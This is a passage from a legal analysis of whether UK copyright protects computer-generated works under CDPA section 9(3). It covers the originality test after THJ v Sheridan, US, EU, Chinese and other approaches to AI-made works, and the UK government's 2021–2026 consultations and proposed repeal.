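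Both sides relied on section 9(3). The claimants named Mitchell as the author. Sheridan's side denied that the charts were original, but argued that if they were, the author was the user, who chose which option to display and over what period. The agreed issues for trial included who the author was "under section 9(3)". City Law Forum's *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works (CGW) in THJ Systems v Sheridan* (2024) observes that one might therefore have expected the courts to interpret the provision.

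The High Court judge found that designing the display had taken enough "skill and labour", and named Mitchell as the author without deciding whether the charts had a human author. By the time of the appeal, Sheridan's side accepted that Mitchell was the author if the charts were original, so only originality was still in dispute.

Lord Justice Arnold held that the trial judge had applied the wrong test. Courts still had to interpret the CDPA's originality requirement, as far as possible, in line with the directive as the European Court had explained it before the end of 2020. The test was therefore whether the charts were Mitchell's own intellectual creation, which is "more demanding" than skill and labour. Blum and Headdon (2023), in *UK Court of Appeal rules on copyright in GUIs*, write that one would have expected earlier cases to cover this thoroughly. But neither side had shown the trial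 judge the relevant rulings.

The charts passed the stricter test anyway. Mitchell had decided where to put each part of a crowded display, which commands to include and in what order, and which fonts and colours to use. He had taken components from someone else's library, but Arnold accepted a comparison with building something out of Lego. Since the creativity was slight, only a close copy would infringe.

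Aronsson-Storrier and Fairhurst (2024), in *Generative AI, originality, and the potential role of contract*, consider whether the judgment leaves section 9(3) any role. Mitchell made the choices that gave the charts their originality, so he could have been their author in the ordinary way. The court also tested the charts for originality even though both sides had pleaded section 9(3), which may suggest that computer-generated works need to be original too. But they accept that this may read too much into the judgment. Their caution seems right, because after the concession about authorship, nobody asked the court to interpret the provision. At a public event about the case, Arnold was reluctant to say whether AI outputs have copyright in the UK, because he expected the question to come before the courts.

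### Why nothing seems to qualify

After *THJ*, Goold's argument that section 9(3) protects nothing runs in five steps:

1. Section 9(3) covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, and section 1 gives these copyright only if they are original.
2. A work is original only if it expresses its author's free and creative choices.
3. Only a human being can make such choices.
4. A computer-generated work, by definition, has no human author.
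5. So no computer-generated work can be original, and section 9(3) protects nothing.

All of this comes from the CDPA and *THJ* except the claim that only humans can make creative choices. That claim has less direct support, since none of the three EU rulings concerned a work without a human author. It rests on Trstenjak's remark and the Court's language about personality and personal touch. Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, takes this language to imply a human mind, and it is hard to read it any other way.

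The UK Government attributes the conflict to the originality test "as it has evolved" since 1988. In *Contradictions of Computer-Generated Works' Protection* (Wolters Kluwer, 2023), the legal scholar Matt Blaszczyk agrees with Goold that the conflict is older. Blaszczyk points out that the old cases also required a work to "originate from the author" and referred to mental labour and judgment.

### A different test for computers

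One solution is to give "original" a different meaning for computer-generated works, such as "new". Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Charting the Parrot's Song*, show that novelty can be measured. They compared collections of AI-generated and human art statistically, and could tell them apart using as few as seven to ten pictures of each kind. Their work is mainly about American law and does not discuss section 9(3), but a court that equated originality with novelty might find such a measure useful.

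Goold rejects this reading because novelty is a test for patents. Two tourists who take nearly identical photographs of Big Ben can each have copyright, even though the second picture adds nothing new. He compares anyone who redefines "original" in this way to Humpty Dumpty, who said a word meant whatever he chose. One reply is that judges have changed the meaning of "original" since 1988 without Parliament altering the word. But they changed it for all authorial works, and because EU law required it. This reading would require a court to give one word in section 1 two meanings, depending on whether the work had a human author.

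Another possibility is to return to the old skill and labour test. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on IP Policy*, a submission to the UN's intellectual property agency, Guadamuz suggests reviving a test that rewards effort and investment. Since Brexit, the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court have been able to depart from older EU rulings, although the Court of Appeal did not do so in *THJ*. Even a full return to the old test would not help the café owner who made a picture of a lighthouse by typing one line. It might help the producer of an expensive weather map, but probably by treating the producer as an ordinary author.

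Guadamuz also defends reading section 9(3) as an exception to the originality requirement. He relies on Lord Beaverbrook's remark that a deemed author makes no "personal, creative effort". If Parliament knew this and protected the work anyway, it can hardly have meant to require creativity. But the remark was about moral rights, and it does not answer Goold's objection that the Act mentions no such exception.

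### As if a person had made it

A court could instead keep the ordinary test and apply it as though a human had made the output. For Aisha's picture of a fox asleep in a wheelbarrow, the court would ask whether the picture would be original if she had painted it, and the answer would almost certainly be yes.

Guadamuz comes close to this approach when he says that the Act settles who the author is, so courts can judge originality case by case. He cites a Chinese court that found an AI-written article original after looking at its structure and logic. Case-by-case judgment fits awkwardly with his other argument, that these works are exempt from the originality test.

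*THJ* offers some support. Arnold said that the test is objective, that artistic merit is irrelevant and that the works themselves are important evidence. But he studied the charts to find out what Mitchell had chosen, and relied on Mitchell's testimony that the look of the program was his "brainchild". The layout of a chart can be evidence of creative choices, but someone must have made those choices.

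Defenders of this approach can answer that section 9(3) already relies on a legal fiction, since a deemed author did not create the work. Guadamuz notes that the law already accepts companies as authors and owners, and asks why it should not have another legal fiction for AI. A court could also treat the picture as the deemed author's own intellectual creation. But the Act only specifies whom to treat as the author, and does not specify whether to treat the work as that person's creation.

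This approach would also make the originality test nearly useless for AI pictures. Goold regards originality as a filter that keeps trivial material free for everyone to use, but if a simple portrait photograph can pass, so can almost anything a modern image generator produces.

### Borrowing the arranger's choices

The creativity might instead come from the person who made the arrangements. Guadamuz argues that training a system can be long and creative work, and that choosing what to train it on and which outputs to keep could amount to intellectual creation. He accepts that typing an opening sentence into a text generator and pressing a button would not be enough, so his argument would not protect the café owner's lighthouse.

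Goold's dilemma applies here too, because an arranger whose choices make the work original is its author in the ordinary sense and does not need section 9(3).

The only way around this problem is to find creative choices that are too remote from the finished work to make someone its ordinary author. For example, an artist might train a model on a few thousand portraits picked for their gloom, then have it generate a face. Her taste would have influenced the picture, but she would not have chosen the nose or the lighting. Section 9(3) could count her earlier choices towards the face's originality, which would give the provision a small but sensible role.

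*Painer* makes this difficult, because the photographer's choices were visible in the particular photograph. Aronsson-Storrier and Fairhurst doubt that a developer could put a personal touch on each of the unlimited images a model might generate, and they have similar doubts about users. In a Chinese case, the same detailed prompt produced entirely different compositions when the user changed the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for generation, so the user had described the picture without deciding its composition. Elmahjub likewise calls a prompt an "initial condition" and argues that influence over an output is not authorship. These doubts leave little room for choices that fall short of authorship but still make a work original. How much control a user needs to become an ordinary author is a separate question.

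### Is the provision empty?

Goold and Blaszczyk conclude that no reading of the provisions is satisfactory. Blaszczyk calls them self-contradictory and practically insignificant. Goold accepts that section 9(3) might have some effect if a court treated it as an exception to the originality requirement, but he sees no good reason to protect computer-generated works.

The UK Government agrees that there "appears to be a legal contradiction", but thinks a court is unlikely to go as far as Goold and Blaszczyk and hold that section 9(3) can never apply, because Parliament clearly intended it to have an effect. It adds that, without case law, nobody can say how to define a work that is "original" yet made wholly by a machine.

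This is a sensible prediction, because judges try to avoid treating an Act's words as pointless. Parliament's intention gives a court a reason to look for a workable meaning, but the government does not say what that meaning should be. A court that gave effect to the provision would probably either treat it as an exception to originality or judge the output as if a person had made it, because these are the readings that would protect ordinary computer output.

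### What repeal would take away

The effect of repeal depends on which reading is correct. The table applies five readings to the café owner's lighthouse and to a weather map that took a lot of work but whose design followed fixed rules.

| Reading of section 9(3) | Copyright in the lighthouse? | Copyright in the weather map? |
|---|---|---|
| Exception to originality | Yes | Yes |
| Judge the output as if a person had made it | Probably | Unlikely, because the rules left no creative choices |
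| Return to skill and labour | Probably not | Yes, but perhaps as an ordinary human-authored work |
| Attribute the arranger's choices to the work | No | Unlikely |
| The provision is empty | No | No |

If section 9(3) protects nothing, anyone may already copy the lighthouse picture, and repeal would only make the law clearer. If a court would adopt either of the first two readings, which give the provision effect, people who generate pictures after repeal would have no copyright in them, so they could not charge for licences or sue a rival for using the same picture on its menus.

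Until a court decides, even a doubtful right can give its claimant bargaining power. A café owner who threatens to sue under section 9(3) might lose, but the other side would have to pay lawyers to argue an untested point, and might prefer to take the picture down. In *THJ*, Arnold thought that the costs of the appeals would greatly exceed what was at stake. Repeal would remove this bargaining power, along with any right that exists.

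Some AI companies might benefit from having no copyright in outputs. Aronsson-Storrier and Fairhurst point out that the CDPA lets researchers with lawful access to a work copy it for non-commercial data analysis, and overrides any contract that says otherwise, but this rule applies only to copyright works. In a case brought by Ryanair, the European Court held that the owner of a database with no legal protection could use a contract to forbid uses the law would otherwise have allowed. If UK courts extended this reasoning to AI outputs, the lack of copyright could make it easier for a developer such as Meta, whose Llama 2 licence restricted the use of outputs to train rival models, to enforce its terms against researchers. However, a contract binds only those who agree to it, and someone who finds an AI-generated picture on a public website usually has no contract with the company whose model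 made it.

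## How other countries treat works made by AI

The case for repealing section 9(3) relies partly on a comparison with other countries. Most give no special protection to works without a human author. The UK Government notes that these include the United States and China, which both attract more AI investment than the UK. Ireland, Hong Kong, India, New Zealand and South Africa all have a provision like section 9(3), four of them in almost the same words as the British Act. The March 2026 report says that a small number of countries have such a provision, but some press coverage has wrongly said that no other country does.

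### The United States: Thaler v Perlmutter

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine. In May 2019 he applied to the US Copyright Office to register a picture it had made, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named the machine as the only author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The Office refused because no human had created the picture. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

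The US Copyright Act does not define "author", so the court looked at how the Act uses the word. An author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, and so must be able to own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. A machine has no such lifespan and no heirs. The judges did not treat any single feature as essential (an author need not have children, for example), but they thought the Act as a whole made sense only if authors were human.

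Thaler also relied on the American rule on works made for hire, under which the law "considers" an employer to be the author of an employee's work. Companies can be authors under this rule, and Thaler argued that the Creativity Machine was his employee. The court answered that the rule transfers rights only in a work that a human first created. Section 9(3) differs mainly in that it provides an author for a work that no human created.

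The UK and the United States at first took a similar view of computers. In 1977 the UK's Whitford Committee compared the computer to a paintbrush, and in 1978 a commission set up by the US Congress called it an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter. Congress kept to that view, while the UK Parliament added a special rule for computer-generated works, section 9(3), in 1988.

The D.C. Circuit denied Thaler a panel rehearing in May 2025, ending his case in that court (*Court of Appeals Order Denying Panel Rehearing*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026, 16 days before the UK Government proposed repeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Supreme Court can still consider human authorship in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider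 Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

The appeals court did not decide whether Thaler himself was the author. He eventually argued that he was, because he had made and used the machine, but the court refused to consider the argument because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office. In the UK, having built and run the system would give him a strong claim to be the deemed author.

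### Prompts, selection and editing in US law

Most people who use AI name themselves, not the machine, as the author, so the question is how much of the work they made. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office considers whether a person determined the expressive elements of the output. It concludes that, with the technology then available, prompts alone did not give a user enough control to count as the author.

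To show why, the Office asked Google's Gemini for an image of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also specified the weather, the lighting and "highly detailed wood". Gemini produced the cat and the pipe but not the wood. It also filled in everything the prompt left out, such as the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office entered the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

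The US Copyright Office compared prompting to commissioning an artist. American courts have held that a client who gives detailed directions, but leaves someone else to carry them out, is not an author. But they held that a man who told a printer exactly how to put together a collection of maps was an author, because the printer did little more than transcribe his instructions. The Office considers that an AI image generator does much more than transcribe a prompt.

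Some of those who responded to the Office's inquiry disagreed. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make the user the author. A publishers' association compared someone who keeps revising a prompt until the picture is right to a painter who keeps adding paint. The Office replied that each new prompt only produces another result left to chance, and that choosing the best one isn't authorship either. Daniel Gervais, another law professor, pointed out that a person who goes to a gallery looking for a picture of an elephant at sunset, and finds one, has not painted it.

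Jackson Pollock is a harder comparison, because he could not control exactly where his paint landed. The Office accepted that he was an author because he chose the colours and layers and made the movements himself. It therefore treats control, rather than predictability, as the test. That distinction is reasonable but depends on how the tools work, and the Office acknowledged that better tools might change its conclusion. A newer model that follows every instruction would include the missing wood, but it would still fill in whatever the prompt did not mention. The Office also noted that systems which rewrite prompts automatically may leave users with less control.

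A user can get copyright in three other ways:

- **Putting in their own work.** The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses and had an AI system turn it into a realistic picture. The Office registered the parts of the drawing that were still visible, but not the lighting or the three-dimensional effect that the system had added.
- **Selecting and arranging.** In a comic book with AI-generated pictures, the Office protected the human-written text and the way the pictures and text were chosen and laid out. It did not protect the pictures individually. An arrangement of only two or three elements is usually not enough.
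- **Editing.** A user can rework an output by hand, or use tools that regenerate one chosen part of a picture at a time. Whether this is creative enough depends on the case, and the copyright covers only what the person contributed.

In the United States, copyright in a work made with AI often protects very little of it. A rival could not reprint a comic with AI-generated pictures, but could put one of the pictures on a T-shirt. Under section 9(3), if the provision works, the picture itself would have copyright. The UK Government reports that the US Copyright Office has registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, so the human author rule has not stopped people who use AI from registering their works there.

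A case in Colorado may test the Office's view of prompts. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He refined it through more than 600 prompts, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, and argues that using AI is no different from using a camera. The U.S. Copyright Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) replies that the image Midjourney produced is not copyrightable and that Allen revised it only modestly in Photoshop. The case was undecided in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and there appears to have been no ruling by December.

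### The European Union

The EU applies the same originality test as the UK but has no special rule for works without a human author. The UK Government thinks wholly AI-generated output is unlikely to have authorial copyright there. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of a 2024 questionnaire, member states broadly agreed that only a natural person can be an author and that AI-generated content can qualify for copyright only if the human creative input was "significant". Most saw no need for new protection.

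The European Parliament also said, in its 2026 recommendations on generative AI, that content generated entirely by AI should not have copyright. *Generative AI and Copyright* (July 2025), a study for its legal affairs committee, had recommended leaving such content unprotected and harmonising the treatment of AI-assisted works. These recommendations are not binding, but they make it unlikely that the EU will adopt anything like section 9(3) soon.

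National courts in the EU have decided few cases on AI-generated works. In one of the best known, a man in Prague used the image generator DALL-E to make a picture of two people signing a contract in a law office, with only their hands visible. A law firm copied the picture from his website and he sued. The court held that an AI tool cannot be an author, and that the man had not proved that he was the author. In another case, in February 2026, a local court in Munich refused copyright in logos made with AI because the user's prompts had not shaped the designs enough to make them the user's own creation. Neither ruling binds courts in other member states, but both are close to the American view of prompts.

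### China: protection through the user

Chinese law has no provision on computer-generated works either, yet some Chinese courts have protected AI images. In *Li v Liu* (2023), Li used the image model Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. Liu used the picture without permission to illustrate a poem. The Beijing Internet Court found that Liu had infringed Li's copyright and ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about £55).

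The court started, as an American court would, from the premise that copyright requires a human author, but it found that Li was the picture's author in the ordinary sense. He had selected more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the settings and the result. The court considered that these choices made the picture his "intellectual achievement" and reflected his personal expression.

China and the United States both require human authorship but disagree about what counts as it. The US Copyright Office has refused to treat Allen's 600 prompts as authorship of his Midjourney image, while Li's 150 prompts helped him win his case in China. The Chinese approach also differs from section 9(3) because the user has to show creative choices, so it would probably not help the café owner with the lighthouse picture.

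Another Chinese court later awarded compensation to a person who had generated an image and then altered it with editing software. According to the UK Government, two businesses had to pay for using the image and an adaptation of it. This case is less striking because the editing might have earned some protection in the United States too.

A court in Zhangjiagang, near Shanghai, however, refused copyright in pictures of a children's chair with butterfly wings, which a designer had created with Midjourney. The designer had sued a company that sold similar chairs, but had no adequate record of how the original pictures were made and could not reproduce them. The court held that the evidence did not show enough creative input. Anyone who wants to rely on *Li v Liu* would therefore be wise to save their prompts and drafts. These rulings do not bind other Chinese courts, so the outcome of future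 cases is hard to predict.

Japan's official guidance falls between the two approaches. The factors it lists are the amount and content of the user's instructions, the number of attempts, the selection from several outputs and any later changes by hand. South Korea is closer to the United States, and protects only the parts a person has changed or the creative arrangement of the whole.

### The countries with a similar rule

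Five other places have a statute that names an author for computer-generated works. All five adopted their rules after the UK.

| Place | Provision | Who is the author | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Copyright and Related Rights Act 2000, section 21(f) | The person who undertakes the arrangements necessary for the work's creation | 70 years after the work is first lawfully made available to the public |
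| Hong Kong | Copyright Ordinance, section 11(3) | The same | 50 years from the end of the year of making |
| New Zealand | Copyright Act 1994, section 5(2)(a) | The same | 50 years from the end of the year of making |
| South Africa | Copyright Act 1978, section 1, as amended | The same | No special term; ordinarily the author's life plus 50 years |
| India | Copyright Act 1957, section 2(d)(vi), as amended | The person "who causes the work to be created" | No special term; ordinarily the author's life plus 60 years |

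India's wording may suit generative AI better than the UK's. It is easier to say that a person who types a prompt "causes" a picture than that they undertake the arrangements necessary for it, but an Indian court could equally decide that the developer caused it.

Ireland's rule is the most awkward because Ireland is in the EU. Its Act covers works generated by a computer where "the author of the work is not an individual", but the work must still be original, and Irish courts must follow the European Court's rulings on what that means. Ireland therefore has the same conflict that makes section 9(3) uncertain, and its courts have less freedom than British ones to depart from those rulings. The March 2026 report correctly says that EU law does not provide for computer-generated works, but it does not mention that Irish law does.

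It does mention Singapore, which does not belong on the list. Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 has no equivalent of section 9(3). In *Asia Pacific Publishing v Pioneers & Leaders* (2011), a dispute between publishers of horse-racing magazines, the Singapore Court of Appeal held that an authorial work needs a human author. The company claiming copyright in tables of racing information lost because it had not identified one. The court recognised that highly automated works might go unprotected as a result. Singapore therefore supports the UK Government's broader point that most countries manage without the protection.

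Hong Kong has a similarly worded provision and has decided to keep it. Its government consulted the public on it in 2024, a few months before the UK opened its own consultation, and announced the decision in early 2025. It considered the existing wording broad enough to cover AI-generated works and saw no need to amend it, although Hong Kong had no body of case law showing that the provision worked. The UK government had similarly little experience of its own provision, but wanted a reason to keep it.

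In 2020, India's Copyright Office registered *Suryast*, an image that an AI painting app called RAGHAV had made by applying the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to a photograph. The Office listed the app as a co-author, and a year later it issued a notice withdrawing the registration. It had not cited section 2(d)(vi), India's provision on computer-generated works. If it had applied that provision, it might have named only the person who used the app. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the same image in December 2023 because the applicant had exercised too little creative control.

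In 2021 an Indian parliamentary committee recommended a separate category of rights for AI-generated works. The government has since concentrated on the use of copyright works to train AI models. In December 2025 the department responsible for copyright proposed a compulsory licence for that use in the first part of a working paper on generative AI, and left the authorship of outputs to a second part.

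Ukraine has gone further than any of these countries in separating AI output from ordinary copyright. Since 2023, Ukrainian law has given a 25-year right in output that a computer program generates without human creative input. The right does not depend on originality, so it avoids the contradiction in section 9(3). It resembles the producer's right that British lobbyists asked for in the 1980s, although it also covers output that costs little to make.

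### Does high investment show that the protection is unnecessary?

The UK Government points out that the United States and China have no special protection for computer-generated works and still attract more AI investment than the UK. It says this "may support the notion" that incentives to develop AI do not depend on such protection. Lord Young had defended the rule in section 9(3) in 1987 as a way to encourage investment in AI systems. If investors needed such protection, one would expect them to avoid countries without it.

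The figures show that a country can have a very large AI industry without the protection, but not that the protection has no effect. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the UK. The United States also has a much larger market and far more venture capital, which could easily hide a small benefit from British copyright law. Per person, investment was about $320 in the United States, $65 in the UK and $7 in China, so the UK, with the protection, does far better than China without it. That gap does not establish that section 9(3) is the reason, and the government's comparison has the same weakness.

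Neither China nor the United States shows what happens when users can never get any copyright in works made with AI. Chinese courts sometimes give users ordinary copyright in AI images, and a US company that edits and arranges AI output can protect much of what it sells.

Developers' statements about their own motives are more direct evidence. The AI company Hugging Face told the U.S. Copyright Office that "very little to no innovation in generative AI" is driven by hopes of copyright in outputs. The Office thought developers already had enough incentives, including patents, trade secrets, copyright in their software and the advantage of being first to market. A few respondents feared that the United States would fall behind countries with stronger protection, but the Office noted that no clear difference in protection between countries had yet emerged. Developers have reasons to play down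 the value of rights that would mostly belong to their customers, so their statements are weaker evidence about the businesses that use AI to make things.

For those businesses, the volume of output is a better guide than investment in AI companies. Universal Music told the Office that an estimated 170 million AI-generated tracks were threatening to dilute the royalties of human musicians. People evidently make AI music in enormous quantities even where they are unlikely to own the composition. This is strong evidence that cheap output needs no further incentive, but much weaker evidence about output that is expensive to produce and easy to copy, such as weather maps, because the number of cheap songs doesn't show how many expensive works were never made.

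A better test would compare investment in one country before and after it introduced or abolished such a rule. Ireland, Hong Kong, India, New Zealand and South Africa cannot provide that test because they introduced their rules decades before generative AI, and Ukraine changed its law during a war, which would also have affected investment. The international comparison makes it hard to argue that section 9(3) is essential to a successful AI industry. It cannot rule out that the provision helps particular British businesses, which only evidence from those businesses could show.

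## 2020 to 2026: from keeping the protection to proposing its removal

Since 2020 the UK government has asked the public three times what should happen to section 9(3). In 2021 and 2024 it asked directly whether people relied on the provision, and hardly anyone could show that they did. The government kept the provision in 2022 because it had too little evidence to justify a change, then proposed repeal in 2026 because it had too little evidence that the provision brought any benefit.

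### The first review

The Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the agency responsible for copyright and patents, began with a call for views on AI, which ran from 7 September to 30 November 2020 and received 92 responses. Technology firms generally said that section 9(3) already covered AI output and should continue to, with the rights going to the owner or user of the system. Most creators and creative businesses wanted output without human creativity to have either no protection or a different kind of protection, according to the *Government response to call for views on artificial intelligence and intellectual property* (2021).

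Their main argument was that machines do not need rewards. A text that takes a person weeks or months to write might take a program a fraction of a second. Creators also feared that they could not compete with content that cost almost nothing to produce. Some added that artists might hold back from creating for fear of infringing rights in AI output. Only this last fear is about copyright in the output, since AI content would compete with human work with or without copyright.

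In March 2021 the government accepted much of this. It agreed that the law was unclear and said there might be a case for "more limited protection, or no protection at all". It promised to consult on both possibilities.

That consultation ran from 29 October 2021 to 7 January 2022. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* set out three options: keep section 9(3), remove it, or replace it with a narrower or shorter right. It gave five years as an example of a shorter term. The new right would have had the same owner as the current one, but it could also have covered the AI's share of a joint creation, such as an illustration with a hand-drawn figure and an AI-generated background. Section 9(3) does not cover that share because it applies only to works with no human author.

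The government said it did not know how much businesses relied on section 9(3), or what kinds of work computers were producing without human creativity. It asked users of the provision to describe the works, the value of the rights they licensed and what they did in countries without such protection.

The consultation received 88 written submissions, and Hogan Lovells' *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property* reports that 61 responses dealt with computer-generated works. Some respondents said that they used section 9(3), but none gave specific evidence of it. The majority nevertheless wanted no change. Many of them saw little sign that the provision had a significant effect, but they did not know what removing it would do in the long run and preferred stability.

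Supporters of leaving the law unchanged had different reasons. The patent attorneys D Young & Co defended the rule on authorship as fit for purpose in *AI & IP consultation*. The British Copyright Council, which represents creators and rights holders, had told the IPO in 2020 that giving copyright to machines would devalue copyright's purpose, which was "to protect human endeavour and spirit". In January 2022 the British Copyright Council (2022) still backed no change "at the current time", but more out of caution about unintended consequences than support for section 9(3).

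On 28 June 2022, the government announced that it would leave the law as it was. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence and IP* gave three reasons: there was no evidence that the protection was harmful, AI was still at too early a stage for a proper evaluation, and a change might have unintended consequences. According to Locke Lord's (2022) summary, it was unclear whether removing the protection would promote or discourage innovation. The government kept open the possibility of amending, replacing or removing the protection later if the evidence supported it.

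In the same announcement, the government proposed a broad copyright exception for developers training AI, a plan it later dropped. The IPO afterwards said that the consultation had produced almost no quantitative evidence on AI training either. Ministers were willing to propose that exception with so little evidence, so a lack of evidence probably does not fully explain why they left section 9(3) alone.

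### How the burden of proof moved

OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the 2022 decision. Generative AI was far more capable and widely available by the time a new government opened another consultation on 17 December 2024. The UK Government (2024) thought these changes justified asking about section 9(3) again.

It again offered three options, though not quite the same ones: keeping the provision, clarifying it or removing it. Clarifying it might mean dropping the originality requirement for computer-generated works, or treating such a work as original if an identical work by a person would be. A shorter term was no longer among the main options.

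The government was now "minded to reject" keeping the provision as drafted. It would prefer to remove the provision if the consultation did not produce enough evidence of positive effects. It said it did not yet take "a definitive view", because AI had changed so much since 2021.

| Option | What would justify it in October 2021 | What would justify it in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Evidence that the protection encourages AI-generated works and investment in AI, without unreasonable costs to others | Evidence that the protection is necessary to encourage AI outputs, and that any legal uncertainty will matter little |
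| Change | Evidence that the protection works as an incentive, but that a more limited right would strike a better balance | Evidence that the protection has economic benefits and that clearer law would increase them |
| Remove | The protection is unnecessary as an incentive, or its costs to others are unreasonable | Too little evidence of positive effects |

The test for keeping section 9(3) was strict from the start. In 2021 the government said it would need to see an incentive effect, and nobody showed it one. It kept the provision anyway because it treated the existing law as the default and wanted evidence of harm before changing it. In 2024, after enormous changes in the technology but no change in the evidence about section 9(3), it made removal the default and asked for evidence of benefit.

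There is a good argument that the provision's defenders should have to justify it. Copyright stops everyone except the owner from copying a work, so it is fair to ask what the public gets in return. The question becomes more pressing as the number of outputs grows, because a right that once covered a few weather maps now potentially covers every picture that anyone in the UK generates on a phone.

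However, the people who benefit from section 9(3) may be unable to prove it. Many probably do not know that they have the right. A business might also benefit because competitors assume that its pictures have copyright and do not copy them, which would produce no licence fees or court cases to report. The government thought the most plausible benefit was that protection might encourage people to adopt AI tools and so raise productivity, but an individual business could hardly measure this indirect effect.

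In its *Summary assessment of options*, published with the consultation, the UK Intellectual Property Office also could not estimate the losses, if any, from removal. It expected any losses to fall on technology companies that were using the right. However, it did not know how many companies used the right, and without case law it could not say what the right was worth.

### Who responded, and what they said

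By 25 February 2025 the government had received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through its online survey and 1,410 by email. Most were about AI training. Fewer than half of respondents answered the questions on computer-generated works. Of the online respondents who did, 78% opposed keeping the current protection.

The result was very different from 2022, when most of a few dozen respondents wanted no change. Some of the difference comes from who took part. According to the UK Government, most responses to the whole consultation reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on templates circulated by organisations. It did not say how many of the answers on section 9(3) came from templates. Thousands of similar letters add little evidence about how businesses use the provision, though the people who sent them may sincerely hold the opinions they express.

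Support for removing the protection had also grown in the creative industries. In 2022 the British Copyright Council preferred to wait, but in 2025 rights holders generally supported removal as long as AI-assisted works kept their copyright. Many individuals feared that AI output would flood the market and devalue human art.

The government acknowledged that the AI users who responded to its consultation might not represent all the sectors that use AI. This gap is serious because users are the people most likely to own rights under section 9(3). A garden centre that generates its own posters, for example, had little reason to read a consultation mainly about how developers train AI models.

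Few AI companies gave detailed views. OpenAI, which claims no copyright in outputs, said that removing the protection would not affect it. The IPO had already noted that some developers waived their rights to outputs. If developers do not claim the rights, any value in them belongs to customers. OpenAI's answer is therefore useful evidence about its own incentives, but it does not show whether a customer who sells generated illustrations would lose money.

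#### The 41% who expected to lose

The answers on how removal would affect respondents' own organisations are hard to reconcile with the other results. Only 34% answered this question, but 41% of those expected a minor or significant negative effect. The government does not say which group the 34% refers to. If it means the 10,110 online respondents, about 1,400 of them expected a negative effect.

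One possible explanation is that people who expected to lose something were more likely to answer. Another is that some respondents wrongly thought their AI-assisted works were at risk. The most common theme in the written answers was that removal would cause confusion and that reform might be better, which suggests that some respondents were worried about the change itself rather than about losing income. The government did not publish the share who expected a positive effect or a breakdown by type of organisation.

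The figure therefore cannot show that many businesses depend on section 9(3), but a substantial minority of those who answered thought they had something to lose. The government's conclusions do not mention this. A follow-up survey of these organisations would have been an obvious way to look for the missing evidence.

The answers on economic effects were weak on both sides. Many respondents only repeated that they wanted removal, and the figures others offered were often guesses. The government cites a creative technology business as using figures to support removal, but the business's argument favours keeping the protection. The business suggested that if AI produced 20% to 30% of the output in gaming or publishing, removal might disrupt those markets and reduce licensing income. As the government noted, this estimate may have included AI-assisted works, which repeal would not affect.

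### Is the incentive still necessary?

The government's economic case starts from the usual reason for copyright. A novel takes a long time to write and very little time to copy, so without protection too few people might write novels. In 1987 ministers applied similar reasoning to computer output, which could be difficult and expensive to produce. In its March 2026 report, the government doubts that the problem still exists for wholly AI-generated works, because each additional work now costs very little to produce.

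This is convincing for most AI pictures. A 50-year monopoly is a large reward for typing a one-line prompt. The café owner who wanted a picture of a lighthouse for the menu would have generated it even without copyright, because it cost almost nothing and was useful at once.

An output can still be expensive to develop when the marginal cost is low. A company might generate 10,000 designs and test them on customers to find the one that sells best, and a competitor who copied that design would avoid the cost of generating and testing the others. Similarly, an AI system might run for weeks to write a complex program, and section 9(3) may be the program's only source of copyright if no person made creative choices. The government expected removal to affect text and images, but its discussion of computer-generated works does not cover AI-written software. A company can make its software harder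 to copy by keeping the source code secret, but it cannot hide a design that it sells to the public.

These examples are plausible, but the government had asked twice for real ones and received almost none. If large firms depended on section 9(3) to protect expensive output, at least a few would probably have said so and given figures. Their silence is stronger evidence than that of small businesses or individuals, because large firms have lawyers who read consultations.

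A few respondents argued instead that AI tools would be less attractive if users could not protect what they made with them. The government had raised the same possibility in 2024, but knew of no evidence that people used AI more in countries with a rule like section 9(3). The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an impact assessment, reports that 25% of UK firms were using some form of AI in January 2026, up from 16% a year earlier. The law on outputs did not change during that year, so these figures cannot show whether it affected adoption. However, many more businesses now have AI outputs they might want to protect than when the consultation closed.

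The argument about investment in AI developers is weaker still. Some respondents predicted that section 9(3) would help the UK industry to grow, but their figures were speculative. Others agreed that removing the protection would discourage AI development and gave this as a reason to remove it. OpenAI's answer, and the amount of investment in countries without the protection, suggest that both groups overestimated the effect.

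### Would repeal help human creators?

Many creators opposed section 9(3) because they thought that copyright should reward people and that protecting machine output devalued human work. The government agrees that copyright "should incentivise and protect human creativity", and says section 9(3) departs from this purpose.

Copyright in sound recordings does the same, yet the government intends to keep it for AI-generated music. The government could defend this copyright as a reward for investment, but the 1988 rule was also meant to encourage investment, so the question would again be whether anyone still needs the incentive. The moral argument alone does not explain why a wholly AI-generated song should keep copyright in its recording but lose it in its music and lyrics.

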